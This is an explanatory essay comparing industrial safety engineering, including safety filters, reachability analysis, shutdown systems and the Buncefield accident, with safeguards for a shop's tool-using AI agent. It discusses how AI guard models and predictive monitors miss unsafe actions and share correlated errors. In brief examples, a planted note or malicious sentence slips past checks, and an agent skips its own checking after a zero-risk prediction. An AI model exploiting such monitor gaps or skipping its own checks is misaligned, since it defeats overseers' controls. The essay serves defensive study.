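In reinforcement learning, a program tries actions, receives a numerical reward for the results and adjusts its policy, the rule that chooses its actions, to earn more. The policy is usually a neural network. *A Survey and Tutorial of Reinforcement Learning Methods in Process Systems Engineering* (Bloor, del Rio Chanona and colleagues, 2025) describes research at every level of the control hierarchy, from basic loops to supply chains. Many of the designs keep a conventional controller in place. In some, the learned policy tunes a PID controller. In one, it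 sets economic schedules for an MPC that enforces the limits, and in another it updates the MPC's model as a catalyst loses activity.

These hybrids exist partly because standard reinforcement learning doesn't guarantee stability. The usual way to add constraints satisfies them only on average, which Bloor and colleagues consider insufficient for most engineering systems. A reactor whose average temperature is safe may still overheat for an hour. *A Decade of Learning-Based Control* (Schoellig, Müller and colleagues, 2026) lists the guarantees of each family of methods, and its entry for reinforcement learning without a model is "none intrinsic". By contrast, a conventional controller keeps the properties of its structure when an algorithm tunes only a few of its settings. The tutorial concentrates on offline learning, in which data collection and training are separate from operation.

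*Optimizing Operation Recipes with Reinforcement Learning for Safe and Interpretable Control* (Brandner and Lucia, 2025) tests this kind of restriction on a simulated reactor that makes polymer in batches. Operators usually run such reactors by a recipe, for example to increase the feed at a certain rate until the contents reach a certain mass, then hold the feed steady. The learned policy could choose only 14 numbers in the recipe, such as the rate, the mass, the temperature setpoint and the settings of the temperature controller, and could not change the steps themselves.

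Brandner and Lucia trained 288 unrestricted policies, which controlled the feed and cooling directly. Only 58 finished all 50 test batches within the time limit, and the best of these broke a constraint in 1.54% of the states it passed through. The best recipe-based policies broke no constraints, and on average finished a batch over an hour sooner than a recipe with fixed, hand-picked numbers. An MPC with a perfect model of the reactor was faster still, but for many real processes such a model is unavailable or too slow to optimise.

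Fifty batches without a violation don't rule out a violation rate of one in 20. Training penalised violations but did not prevent them, so the only safeguards were the recipe and its permitted values. The results also come from simulation, and apart from a few field trials, learned controllers have not yet been proven on working plants.

### What changes in an AI agent

The shop's agent can change in at least four ways while it is in service. It may save notes about customers and past cases and read them later. The owner may fine-tune it, which means training the language model further on the shop's own records. The agent may write small programs and keep them as new tools. Finally, the supplier may replace the underlying model. The industrial remedies apply to these unevenly:

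| What changes | Can the owner freeze it? | Can the owner bound it? | Can the owner schedule it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saved notes | Yes, but the agent then repeats old mistakes | Yes, by number, format and age | Yes, with approved notes for each type of job |
| Weights, through fine-tuning | Yes | Yes, by size of change, with unknown effect | Yes, by switching between tested versions |
| Tools the agent writes | Yes, after a review | Yes, by permissions and permitted inputs | Yes, by offering each tool only for jobs it was tested on |
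| The supplier's model | Only while the supplier keeps the old version running | No | Only among versions still on offer |

Tools the agent writes for itself are the easiest to control, since they stay the same until somebody edits them and a person can read and test them before the agent uses them. The supplier's model is the hardest, and the owner can do little except review each update before relying on it. Nobody can freeze the agent's input during a task, because everything it reads, including a customer's email, becomes part of the input that determines its next action.

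The shop's agent can also lack varied data. Suppose it asks for a photo of the damage before it pays any claim, and the records show that only 1% of claims are false. If the agent learned from these records, it might conclude that photos are a waste of time and stop asking for them. False claims would then rise, because the photos had been discouraging them. Anderson mentions the same problem in adaptive control, where a model fitted under one controller may be valid only for a limited range of controllers, so a change based on the model can make the loop unstable.

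Once the photos stop, the agent also gets no more data on which claims are false. The owner could restore some of that data by requiring a photo for a randomly chosen one in twenty claims. This is a deliberate test signal, and as in the reactor it has a drawback, which here is that it annoys customers.

Other remedies have rough equivalents too. Deleting notes after 30 days works like leakage. Requiring five similar cases before the agent saves a general lesson works like a dead zone, although one dishonest customer could supply all five. A confidence index would be harder to imitate. Software could measure how closely a message resembles those in the shop's tests and switch to standard replies when the match is poor, but adding one malicious sentence to an ordinary complaint would barely change the match.

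Bounds carry over least well, because a bound is useful only if someone knows how it affects behaviour. In the example from Rohrs and colleagues, an engineer can calculate that slow drift is harmless as long as k stays below 17. No comparable calculation exists for a language model's weights, so a limit on how far fine-tuning may move them is a poor guide to what the model will do. A small change may have no visible effect, or it may alter the response to one particular phrase. Limiting the change in measured behaviour is better but still leaves gaps. If up to 0.1% of the answers to 10,000 test messages may change, those ten answers could be the only ones about disputed card payments.

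Notes have the same problem. A 50-character limit still allows "Always approve refunds without checking." Restricting notes to fixed fields, such as preferred language and delivery day, does bound their effect, because the owner can test every permitted value.

The owner could go further and copy the fixed recipe. A refund procedure might let the agent choose only a waiting time from four options, an offer from five, and whether to ask for a photo. That makes 40 combinations, few enough for the shop to check how each one affects payments before the agent may use it. The agent could learn which combination suits which complaint, but it could not learn a new kind of action or a better procedure. A customer with an unusual problem would have to wait for a person.

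## Checking each action before it takes effect

The shop can test all 40 versions of a fixed refund procedure before its agent uses any of them. An agent that writes its own messages and picks its own sequence of tool calls could do too many different things to test in advance, and so could a controller that can move a valve to any position every second. Engineers can instead check each action just before it takes effect. Permission rules do this simply, by comparing a tool call with fixed values. A safety filter predicts the state an action would lead to, and replaces the action if the system might be unable to stay within its limits from that state.

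### Within the limit but too late to stop

Suppose a vessel may hold at most 20 bar, and its pressure is rising at 4 bar a minute. The controller can slow the rise by opening a vent, but the vent opens gradually and cuts the rate by at most 2 bar a minute each minute. Stopping the rise therefore takes two minutes. The rate averages 2 bar a minute during that time, so the pressure climbs another 4 bar. If the controller waits until 20 bar to open the vent, the pressure will reach 24. At 17 bar the vessel is still within its limit, but the pressure will reach 21 whatever the controller does.

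The further rise equals the square of the rate, divided by twice the fastest possible cut. The vessel can stay within its limit only if

pressure + rate² ÷ 4 ≤ 20.

| Rate of rise (bar a minute) | Highest safe pressure (bar) |
|---|---|
| 0 | 20 |
| 2 | 19 |
| 4 | 16 |
| 6 | 11 |
| 8 | 4 |

The permitted region includes all pressures up to 20 bar. The safe set, from which the vessel can still stay within that limit, is smaller, and it shrinks quickly as the rate of pressure rise increases. A fixed alarm at 16 bar would be too late if the pressure were rising by 6 bar a minute and needlessly early if it were rising by 2 bar a minute.

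Every state in the safe set has at least one available action that leads to another state in the set. Control engineers call this control invariance, and it means a filter can always keep the system inside the set.

### The parts of a filter, and the Simplex architecture

*From Refusal to Recovery* (Pandya, Bland and colleagues, 2025) divides a safety filter into a monitor that checks whether a proposed action would keep the system safe, a fallback policy that supplies a safer action, and a switching rule that decides which action takes effect. For the vessel, the monitor calculates what pressure + rate² ÷ 4 would be after the proposed action. If the result would exceed 20, the switching rule applies the fallback policy, which opens the vent as fast as possible. The filter doesn't depend on how the controller chooses its actions, so engineers can put it around any controller.

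The Simplex architecture applies this division to a whole control system. A controller too complex for engineers to verify runs the plant nearly all the time. A small piece of logic switches to a simpler, verified controller while that controller can still bring the plant under control. Safety then depends on the sensors, the switching logic and the simple controller. Mistakes in the complex controller do not make the plant unsafe, provided that controller cannot bypass the switch.

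The pressure at which the simple backup controller takes over has to suit what that controller can do. If the backup can cut the rate of rise by only 1 bar a minute each minute, the pressure climbs 8 bar before it stops rising, so the backup must take over at 12 bar instead of 16. A plant with a weak backup therefore has to run further from its limit, which costs money. Improving the backup may be worth more than improving the main controller.

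### Three ways to find the boundary

One line of algebra gives the vessel's safe set. Most systems have more variables and no such formula, so engineers use one of three methods.

Reachability analysis calculates the whole safe set in advance. For each state, it finds the smallest margin to the limit that the system would ever have if the controller did its best from then on:

V(state) = the largest value, over all possible controllers, of the smallest future margin.

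The state is safe if V is at least zero. For the vessel, V = 20 − pressure − rate² ÷ 4. *On Safety and Liveness Filtering Using Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis* (Borquez, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2023) also includes the worst disturbance the system might meet. If a surge of heat could cancel a quarter of the vent's effect, the pressure would rise 5.3 bar before it stopped, and the filter would have to act at 14.7 bar. The system then stays within its limit for any disturbance up to the assumed size, if it starts in the safe set and the model is right.

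The calculation usually covers a grid of states, which grows quickly with the number of variables. At 100 values per variable, two variables need 10,000 points and six need a trillion. *Predictive control barrier functions* (Wabersich and Zeilinger, 2021) puts the practical limit at three or four variables. For a simulated rocket landing with six variables, Borquez and colleagues trained a neural network for about two hours to approximate V. They estimated its error from samples, so the result holds with high confidence rather than certainty.

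A control barrier function takes less work. Engineers look for a function b that is at least zero throughout some safe region, and require every action to satisfy

rate of change of b ≥ −γ × b,

where γ is a positive number they choose. As b approaches zero, it may fall only more and more slowly, so it never becomes negative. The filter picks the action closest to the proposed one that meets this condition. For the vessel, b can be the same expression as V. With γ = 1 per minute, and the pressure rising at 4 bar a minute, the two filters act as follows:

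| Pressure (bar) | Cut in the rate that the reachability filter imposes | Cut that the barrier filter imposes |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | None | None |
| 14 | None | At least 1 bar a minute each minute |
| 16 | 2 bar a minute each minute | 2 bar a minute each minute |

The reachability filter gives the controller the most freedom, then intervenes with full force. Borquez and colleagues note that this makes control jerky, and design smoother versions. The barrier filter intervenes earlier and more gently, though a larger γ makes it wait longer and then brake harder.

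The barrier's guarantee holds only if, at every state in the region, some available action meets the condition. The obvious choice, b = 20 − pressure, fails this test because at 19 bar the condition allows the pressure to rise by at most 1 bar a minute, and if it is already rising at 4 bar a minute, no action can slow it to that rate instantly. According to Schoellig and colleagues, a valid function is generally hard to find for nonlinear systems and usually covers only part of the safe set. Once engineers have one, the filter needs little computing.

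At every step, a predictive safety filter looks for a new plan that obeys every limit, ends in a small set of states where engineers have shown that a simple controller is safe, and starts as close as possible to the proposed action. Suppose the vessel's controller proposes to let the pressure rise at 4 bar a minute for one more minute. From 12 bar, the pressure would reach 16 and then, with the vent opening at full speed, exactly 20, so the filter allows the action. From 13 bar, it would reach 21, so the filter opens the vent instead.

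If a plan exists at the start and the model is exact, one exists at every later step, for the same reason as in MPC with a terminal set. However, this method requires solving an optimisation problem at every step. Model predictive shielding, a variant that needs less computation, simulates one fixed backup policy and checks that it would keep the system safe after the proposed action. This resembles Simplex, with a simulation as the switching logic.

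A filter also has to check often enough. If it checks the vessel only once a minute, the pressure can rise by 4 bar between checks even if the rate stays the same. *Safe-SDL* proposes barrier functions for laboratories where an AI plans experiments, but notes that the mathematics assumes continuous monitoring while the AI sends one command at a time. It therefore treats each command as a transaction. The software reserves the equipment, simulates the command, tests the result against the limits, carries out the command under observation and confirms the outcome. If a step fails, the software cancels the transaction and rolls back the changes. Rollback can restore a booking or a database record, but it can't separate two liquids that the robot has already mixed.

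### When the model is slightly wrong

Suppose the vessel is at 15.9 bar and rising at 4 bar a minute when an unexpected burst of heat adds half a bar. The pressure will now peak at 20.4 bar even with the vent opening at full speed. No plan can keep the pressure within the limit, so the predictive filter's calculation has no solution, and the filter produces no action just when one is needed. Engineers can design the filter to handle disturbances up to a certain size, but a larger one causes the same failure.

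Wabersich and Zeilinger's recovery method first uses slack variables, like those in MPC, to find the smallest total constraint violation that any plan would need. Among the actions that need no more violation than that, it then chooses the one closest to the proposed action. It never relaxes the limits on valves and other inputs.

This always produces an action, but the system could remain outside the safe set indefinitely. Wabersich and Zeilinger therefore make the limits slightly stricter for each later step of the plan and apply a barrier function to the last step. As time passes, each planned state moves to an earlier place in the plan, where the limit is looser, so the total violation shrinks and the system returns towards the safe set. The proof assumes that the model is accurate after the disturbance and that the system has not strayed too far. They demonstrated the method in two simulations,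 including one of a vehicle.

The vessel still peaks at 20.4 bar, so the recovery helps only if the engineers set the filter's limit far enough below the pressure that would damage the vessel.

### Safe but stuck

Even with a perfect model, the safe action closest to the proposed one may be useless. In *Predictive Safety Filter for Multi-Modal Learned Policies*, Jun and Joa (2026) simulated a car whose learned policy proposes four ways to reach a parking space. In the 50 scenarios where a wall blocked the policy's preferred routes, a filter that corrected only the top proposal never got the car to a space. In a typical run, the car stopped safely in front of the wall. Across 100 scenarios, half of them with the wall, a filter that considered all four proposals together got the car to a space 99 times, with no collisions.

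For tool calls, "closest" often has no clear meaning. A $100 refund is close to a $150 one, but if an agent proposes to email a customer's records to a stranger, no slightly different email is an obvious replacement. In such cases, the filter needs a fallback that someone wrote for the purpose or one that it has learned.

### ReGuard, a filter trained on outcomes

Pandya and colleagues built a learned filter for language-model agents, called ReGuard. They took a small language model, Llama-3.2-1B, and trained it further by reinforcement learning in simulation. It reads a text description of the situation and scores each possible action. In simplified form,

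score = the smaller of (the margin just after the action, the best score available at the next step).

This score is the value function V from reachability analysis, learned by trial and error. Ordinary reinforcement learning adds up rewards, so a long stretch of good driving can outweigh a crash. Here the worst moment determines the score. ReGuard lets the agent's action go ahead if the score is above zero and otherwise substitutes its own.

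In the first of three simulated settings, the car had to pass obstacles by steering left, right or straight on. Pandya and colleagues compared how well different models could keep it safe when they did the steering themselves:

| What steered the car | Reached the goal | Hit an obstacle or left the road |
|---|---|---|
| Filter that sees the true state | 85.2% | 13.2% |
| ReGuard | 77.3% | 18.8% |
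| Policy trained on an AI judge's verdicts | 44.4% | 55.6% |
| GPT-5 with minimal reasoning | 39.5% | 59.4% |
| GPT-4o | 31.7% | 68.2% |

ReGuard's performance was fairly close to that of the filter with perfect information, although ReGuard had only text. The comparison with general-purpose models is weak evidence about current ones, because newer models have replaced all those tested and GPT-5 ran with almost no reasoning. A failure rate of nearly one in five runs is also far higher than any plant would accept from a shutdown system.

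The monitor, ReGuard's weaker part, identified only 56% of the actions from which the fallback could not recover. It overestimated the fallback's ability to rescue the car later, which is a dangerous error for a filter.

Pandya and colleagues then applied ReGuard to three language-model agents of different sizes, without retraining it for each. All three had their highest success rate with ReGuard. A guardrail that could only stop the agent had the lowest failure rate, but only because the simulation ended when the agent was stopped, whereas a real car would have kept moving. The agents succeeded no more often with this guardrail than with none.

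The researchers also gave this stop-only guardrail a recovery policy that had reached the goal in 81.9% of runs when it steered by itself. This hardly helped, because the guardrail's monitor checked only whether the next action would cause a crash. It therefore triggered the recovery policy when the car was still within its limits but already outside the safe set.

In the shopping test, an agent had to bring a cart below a $50 budget by removing at most five items. The safe set here consists of the carts that can still be brought below budget with the removals left. A cart with ten $12 items starts outside it, because removing five leaves $60. An agent can also leave the safe set by removing cheap items first. ReGuard succeeded with seven of eight starting carts, the same as GPT-4o, while the small model it was trained from succeeded with five. With only eight carts, a score of seven is consistent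 with a true success rate from about 47% to nearly 100%, so the test can't show that the training helped.

In the third setting, ReGuard advised a driver simulated by another language model. When ReGuard gave advice only at moments it classified as dangerous, the success rate rose from 44.9% to 64.2%. With a driver that followed only urgent advice, the rate rose from 26.4% to 41.6%, and ReGuard learned to describe the danger and write the instruction in capitals. But Pandya and colleagues had supplied ReGuard with the correct manoeuvre, so this tested how well it persuaded the driver. ReGuard intervened in 62% and 72% of steps, and a human driver might soon ignore that many warnings.

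ReGuard needs a simulator that reports outcomes reliably. Building one is easy for a shopping cart, where addition gives the total, but Pandya and colleagues acknowledge that it is an open problem for many other jobs. They also trained each filter for one fixed definition of safety, so a filter may not transfer to a shop with different rules.

### Newer filters that predict consequences

Other developers use a general language model, without special training, to predict what an action will lead to. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested this approach in *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer*, using much newer models than Pandya and colleagues did, though they did not test ReGuard itself. Agents did digital work under rules about tools and data in one set of tasks, and simulated household chores in the other. In the strictest version, the predictor checked eligible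 actions and blocked risky ones.

| Agent and predictor | Digital work: score for keeping the rules, without → with filter | Household: tasks confirmed as done safely, without → with filter |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 76.8 → 85.1 | 23.0% → 22.4% |
| Gemini-3.7-Flash | 69.5 → 72.2 | 20.4% → 33.0% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 64.4 → 74.5 | 28.3% → 21.2% |
| GPT-5.6-Terra | 72.5 → 78.3 | 27.5% → 26.0% |

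The filter helped every model with digital work, which is closest to what the shop's agent does, but on household chores the share of tasks done safely fell for three of the four models. With the filter, the agents used about 6.3 times as many tokens (the units of text that a model processes) on digital tasks and 3.2 times as many on chores. When the agents could decide whether to consult the predictor, two of the four followed the digital rules slightly less well than they did without it.

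Part of the benefit depended little on prediction. When Zhao and colleagues replaced the predictor's explanations with irrelevant text for the Qwen model, its rule-keeping score rose another 3.5 points, while task completion fell by 10.5. When they inverted the predictions, the rule-keeping score rose to 90.1 and task completion dropped to 13.7 out of 100. An agent that gets little done breaks few rules, so a safety score is hard to interpret without the completion score.

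They also tried running each action in a copy of the environment, which gave the filter the real result of the next step. This did no better than the model's prediction, scoring 84.7 for keeping the rules and 78.3 for completion. As with the stop-only guardrail, checking only the next step misses harm that builds up over several steps. Predictions further ahead were less reliable, and several models missed many more risky actions even though their overall accuracy held up. Accuracy is misleading because most actions are harmless. If 5 actions in 100 are risky, a predictor that labels every action safe is 95% accurate.

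These filters also lack an independent fallback policy. They return a blocked action to the agent that proposed it, which then proposes another. Zhao and colleagues describe a case in which the agent treated a prediction of zero risk as a reason to proceed without checking anything itself. Yu (2026) likewise concludes in *Towards Safe World Models*, a review of 163 works, that accurate prediction does not establish safety, since errors can enter through observations, memory, planning or execution.

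### The dispute over world models

Every filter relies on a model to predict an action's effects, and researchers disagree about whether anyone can build a good enough model outside a controlled setting. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) argues that this is possible and that powerful AI systems will need such models. It proposes that each of these systems come with a world model, which describes mathematically how the system's outputs affect the world, and a safety specification, which defines the acceptable effects. A verifier then proves that the system meets the specification in the model, or puts an upper bound on the probability that it does not.

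"Towards Guaranteed Safe AI" ranks world models by how much safety each would provide. At level 1, the model is a trained black-box simulator. At level 3, human experts have fully audited the model, and at level 4 there is a proof that it correctly simplifies the laws of physics. Level 5 needs no model because the specification holds in every possible world. The language models that Zhao and colleagues used as predictors are at about level 1, so the poor long-range predictions of those models are not evidence against audited ones. A cap on refunds is close to level 5 because it holds whatever the customers do.

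Dalrymple and colleagues give three replies to the objection that the world is too complex to model. One is that a model can include its own uncertainty. If it is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a plan that is safe in the model is safe in reality over n steps with probability at least

(1 − ε)ⁿ.

With ε at one in a thousand, this is 90% after 100 steps but only 37% after 1,000. Keeping it at 99% for 1,000 steps requires an ε of about one in 100,000. The calculation also requires knowing ε. Engineers can estimate it for a reactor from years of data, but the shop's customers adapt, so next year's error rate may be higher than last year's.

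Dalrymple and colleagues' second reply is that accurate world models must be possible, because an AI would need one to carry out complicated and dangerous plans reliably. But a model that is good enough for the AI may not be enough for a verifier. The verifier has to account for every way an action could cause harm, whereas the AI only has to find one plan that works. The verifier's guarantee must also cover every outcome in advance, while the AI can correct its plan as it goes. And if the AI's model is inside a neural network, the verifier can't use it without being able to read it. Dalrymple and colleagues themselves doubt that a model of human behaviour can be both accurate and understandable.

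Finally, they point out that every approach to safety rests on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least makes them explicit. But some approaches, such as the refund cap, need far fewer assumptions than others.

Dickson (2024) argues in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* that proofs apply to systems of symbols and never to the world. For example, engineers used a formal tool to check the software of the Perseverance Mars lander. The check ruled out certain bugs in the program, but it did not guarantee a safe landing or rule out a faulty transistor. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and according to one analysis Dickson cites, software accounts for only about a fifth of the risk. Similarly, self-driving cars do not come with a proof that they won't crash.

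Dickson also considers the most worrying threats too complex to model. Predicting whether a new virus would harm people would require simulating the human body's 36 trillion cells over years. In 2022, a leading simulation covered one very simple cell for 20 minutes. Measuring the starting conditions would be just as hard, since a map of a millionth of a human brain filled 1.4 petabytes. Hatfield-Dodds makes the same objection in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* and compares the demand to a thousand years of progress in microbiology.

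Safety usually requires less detail than this. Engineers run reactors without simulating molecules, because a cautious estimate of how fast the contents can heat is enough to set a trip. A commenter on Dickson's post calls the virus example a straw man, because the actual proposals included narrower goals, such as a DNA synthesiser that provably cannot make certain listed pathogens. Such a machine needs a list of sequences rather than a model of the body, but it would not protect against a dangerous sequence that nobody had listed.

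Omohundro, whose work with Tegmark is the other main work Dickson criticizes, replied in the comments that nobody needs to verify arbitrary systems, because engineers can design new ones that can be verified. An untrusted AI could supply a design together with a proof, and a simple trusted program could check the proof. Omohundro also cited forecasts that AI would reach a doctoral level at proving theorems by 2026. AI has since passed that level, so proofs are no longer the main obstacle. Dickson had already accepted that AI would help with proofs, and expected the models and specifications to be the difficult part.

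Another commenter gave an example close to the work of a tool-using agent. Suppose we want to prove that a program will never send a series of ordinary-looking requests that triggers an unknown bug in someone else's database server. The proof would need a description of every outside system the program might reach, including the bugs nobody has found. Omohundro's answer works for the shop's own payment software, which the owner can design for verification, but not for the servers and people at the other end of the agent's tool calls.

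Dickson's last objection is that a customer can't tell whether a proof describes the system that is running, especially when the system is a chatbot on a company's servers. This is a serious problem for a proof about the language model, which the supplier may replace overnight, but much less serious for a proof about a filter on the shop's own computer.

Two later works extend the argument in opposite directions. Young, in *On the Computational, Informational, and Physical Foundations for AI Safety*, argues that the limits on specifying safe behaviour are fundamental, partly because even simplified forms of self-verification are NP-complete. That result concerns the hardest cases, though, which engineers may be able to avoid by design. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) proposes that agents learn models that a verifier can analyse, and points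 to methods that measure how far a learned model departs from its environment. These measurements help only while the environment behaves as it did when they were taken.

### Allowing for whatever people might do

Dalrymple and colleagues suggest a way to model people without predicting what they will do. The model specifies a set of possible behaviours, and the verifier must show that the system is safe for all of them. A critic commenting on *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, a reply from the proponents' side, asked how anyone could produce such a set for human psychology. Another comment there dismisses the idea that a set could be both wide enough to be correct and narrow enough to be useful.

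For some of the shop agent's actions, a very wide set is good enough. Suppose the shop has $10,000 in the bank, owes $6,000 for stock it can't cancel, and keeps $1,000 for refunds. A filter can assume that no customer buys anything more. Its fallback is to order nothing more and to stop paying refunds once the $1,000 is gone. The filter then allows an order of up to $3,000, because the shop could still pay its bills, and blocks a larger one. This is a predictive filter with a fixed backup policy, and it needs only arithmetic and a correct list of debts. The owner can loosen the filter by assuming at least $500 of sales a week, at the risk of being wrong.

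The same approach is not useful for messages. If the model includes every possible customer reaction, some reaction to each message will cause harm, so the filter would have to block every message. To let any through, the owner has to rule out some reactions, which requires a judgement about people that no verifier can check.

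## Building a separate shutdown system

A safety filter often depends on the same thermometer as the controller it checks. If the thermometer sticks at 80 °C while the reactor heats up, the controller adds no cooling and the filter doesn't correct it. The plant's separate shutdown system has to work even when that thermometer fails.

Koelemij states that a controller should not be its own last layer of protection, because even a capable one can fail, receive bad data or react too slowly. IEC (2003), a guide to applying the main standard for shutdown systems in process plants, adds practical reasons for separating the two. If the controller and the shutdown system share a valve and it sticks open, the same fault causes the emergency and prevents the shutdown. Separation also lets engineers change the control software without disturbing the shutdown functions, and makes those functions easier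 to validate.

In a safety instrumented system, a sensor measures a variable such as pressure, a logic unit compares the reading with the trip point, and a final element, usually a valve, acts on the process. In one of IEC's examples, the system protects a reactor from overpressure by shutting its inlet valves. Before building such a system, engineers specify the trip point, the safe state and how fast the system must reach it. For a heater, cutting the steam below 10% of its flow within a minute may be enough, while other processes need a tight shut-off within seconds. The specification also covers how operators restart the plant. HSE advises that a trip should not reset itself without good justification.

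### How often the system may fail

Two standards govern these systems. IEC 61508 covers electrical and programmable safety systems in general, and IEC 61511 applies it to process plants. Both grade each safety function by a safety integrity level, or SIL. For functions that seldom have to act, the level depends on the average probability of failure on demand, which is the chance that the function does not work when the plant needs it. Silmetric's *Practical SIS design and SIL verification* (2014) reproduces the bands:

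| Level | Probability of failure on demand | Reduces accidents by a factor of |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 0.01 to 0.1 | 10 to 100 |
| SIL 2 | 0.001 to 0.01 | 100 to 1,000 |
| SIL 3 | 0.0001 to 0.001 | 1,000 to 10,000 |

A fourth level exists, but IEC warns that it is difficult to achieve in process plants. To qualify for a level, a shutdown function must have a low enough probability of failure and also meet the standards' requirements for system architecture and for avoiding design errors. The level applies to the whole function from sensor to valve, so an excellent sensor can't make up for a poor valve.

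The dangerous failures are mostly hidden ones. A shutdown valve that has seized open looks the same as a healthy open valve until it has to close. As HSE's *Proof Testing of Safety Instrumented Systems in the Onshore Chemical / Specialist Industry* explains, the chance of a hidden failure grows until a test reveals it and somebody repairs it. Suppose such failures occur at a rate of 0.02 a year, or once in 50 years, and engineers test the system every year. The chance that it has failed is zero just after a test and about 0.02 just before the next one, so the average is

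failure rate × time between tests ÷ 2 = 0.02 × 1 ÷ 2 = 0.01.

This is on the border between SIL 1 and SIL 2. The formula assumes that every test finds every fault, but HSE's inspectors see tests that miss some. For example, nobody can test a canister of explosion-suppressing powder by firing it, because that destroys it. If the yearly test misses a tenth of the faults, which then stay hidden until an overhaul every ten years, the average rises to 0.009 + 0.01 = 0.019, nearly double.

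### Multiplying the layers

Engineers combine the shutdown system with other protections in a layers-of-protection calculation. They start with the frequency of an initiating event and multiply it by the probability that each layer fails. Suppose the reactor's cooling control fails once in ten years. An alarm calls the operator, who fails to take the right action 1 time in 10, HSE's typical figure for a well-designed system. The trip then fails 1 time in 100:

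0.1 × 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.0001 accidents a year.

That is one accident in 10,000 years. If the company's target is 0.00001 a year, the rate is ten times too high. The company could add a relief valve that fails at most 1 time in 10, or test the trip every five weeks instead of every year, which lowers the trip's failure probability to about 0.001.

A plant could also add a second shutdown system, but the benefit depends on whether the two fail independently. IEC describes a shutdown system that reduces risk by a factor of about 3,300. Two of these would reduce risk by less than the factor of ten million obtained by multiplying their individual factors, because they use similar technology and may share a specification, a maintenance crew or a frozen air line. IEC suggests pairing the system with something simpler and different, such as a single switch with relay logic and its own valve. The calculated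 reduction for that combination is a factor of about 430,000, though the actual reduction would be somewhat smaller.

As with the shop's ten agents, a small overlap in the causes of failure makes joint failure much more likely. If two trips each fail on 1 demand in 100, and a tenth of each trip's failures have a cause that disables both, they fail together at least ten times as often as independent trips would.

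### Buncefield: two protections that failed together

Both protections on a petrol tank at the Buncefield oil depot, north of London, failed in December 2005. This account follows *Buncefield*, the official report on the underlying causes by the Competent Authority, the two regulators responsible for major hazard sites in England and Wales.

Tank 912 had a gauge that showed the level in the control room and triggered three alarms at increasing heights. Above these was an independent switch that should have closed the incoming pipelines automatically. On the evening of 10 December, petrol started flowing into the tank. At 03:05 the gauge stuck below all three alarm levels, so no alarm sounded. The switch did not work either. By 05:37 petrol was spilling from the roof vents, and it formed a vapour cloud about 360 metres across. Just after 06:00 the cloud exploded, probably ignited by the firewater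 pump as it started. More than 250,000 litres had escaped. The explosion injured over 40 people and killed nobody, and the fire burned for five days.

The switch had a test lever. Raising it simulated a full tank, and returning it to horizontal put the switch back into service. A third position, below horizontal, was meant for tanks where the switch detects a low level, and in that position the switch could not detect a full tank. A padlock was supposed to hold the lever horizontal. Staff at the contractor, Motherwell Control Systems, apparently thought the padlock was only there to prevent tampering, so they did not fit it. Without the padlock, the lever could be left in the lower position after a test or fall into it.

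HSE's *Safety alert to operators of COMAH oil/fuel storage sites* warned that such a switch could appear to work normally when tested but not work afterwards. The reliability formula assumes that a test brings the chance of a hidden failure back to zero, but here a successful test could disable the switch. The manufacturer later added a pin that stops the lever from dropping below horizontal.

The gauge and the switch were different devices that failed in different ways, so a search for shared components might have found nothing wrong. But both depended on Motherwell, which installed the switch and maintained the gauge, and on the site's managers, who did not keep track of faults in either. The gauge had stuck 14 times since the end of August, but the operations manager didn't know how often. In 2004 the tank had stayed in use for nearly three months with a switch that staff knew was broken.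 The regulators point out that a fault in either device made the site depend more on the other.

The sticking also undermines any estimate of how often the switch would be needed. The gauge stuck fourteen times in 102 days, a rate of about 50 a year. Most of those episodes did not threaten an overflow, because somebody noticed or the tank was not close to full. But an engineer who had assumed one gauge failure in ten years would have underestimated the rate by a factor of 500.

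The supervisors' computer screen also had a red emergency stop button meant to close the tank valves. Nobody had ever connected it, and several supervisors didn't know that. The official investigation board later called for independent, automatic overflow protection. Process Engineering's *Lessons from Buncefield* explains that safety then does not depend on somebody answering an alarm.

### One dangerous call a day

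Suppose the online shop's agent makes 10,000 tool calls a day and one of them is dangerous, such as a large refund to a fraudster. A barrier that fails 1 time in 100 would let through

365 × 0.01 = 3.65

dangerous calls a year. The reactor's trip has the same failure probability but contributes to one accident in 10,000 years, because the reactor rarely needs it. HSE classes a protection that has to act more than once a year as high demand, and rates it by failures per hour instead of failures per demand.

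Two barriers with the same average of 0.01 can behave very differently. One might miss a random 1 in 100 dangerous calls, so that three or four get through in a typical year. Another might work perfectly until it breaks, which happens once in 50 years, and then stay broken until the annual test, letting through nothing in most years and about 180 calls in a bad one. The shop can easily limit the second kind of failure by sending a forbidden test payment every day and checking that the barrier stops it, which is much cheaper than testing a valve on a running plant. But daily tests don't help with a barrier that misses 1 call in 100 even when it is working properly.

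A miss rate of 1 in 100 is probably optimistic for a language model that screens tool calls. *OSGuard* (2026) tested such models on the actions of agents that operate a computer. The most even performer scored 0.76 on unsafe actions, a score that combines the share of unsafe actions it caught with the share of its warnings that were correct. If those two shares were equal, it missed about a quarter of the unsafe actions. At that rate, a guard would miss 88 a year at the shop. A guard that wrongly stops 1% of harmless calls would interrupt the shop 100 times a day.

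### Whether a second model is independent

An owner might add a second guard model from another company and block any call that either one rejects. If each model misses 1 dangerous call in 100 and their mistakes are independent, together they miss only 1 in 10,000, and fewer than four dangerous calls get through in a century. But research since 2025 shows that language models' mistakes are far from independent.

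*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the wrong answers of more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. Models from the same company agreed more often, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies and had different designs. This suggests that buying two of the best models may give less protection than you would expect from their individual scores.

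Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, estimated how many independent opinions a panel of models is worth:

effective votes = number of judges ÷ (1 + (number of judges − 1) × average correlation).

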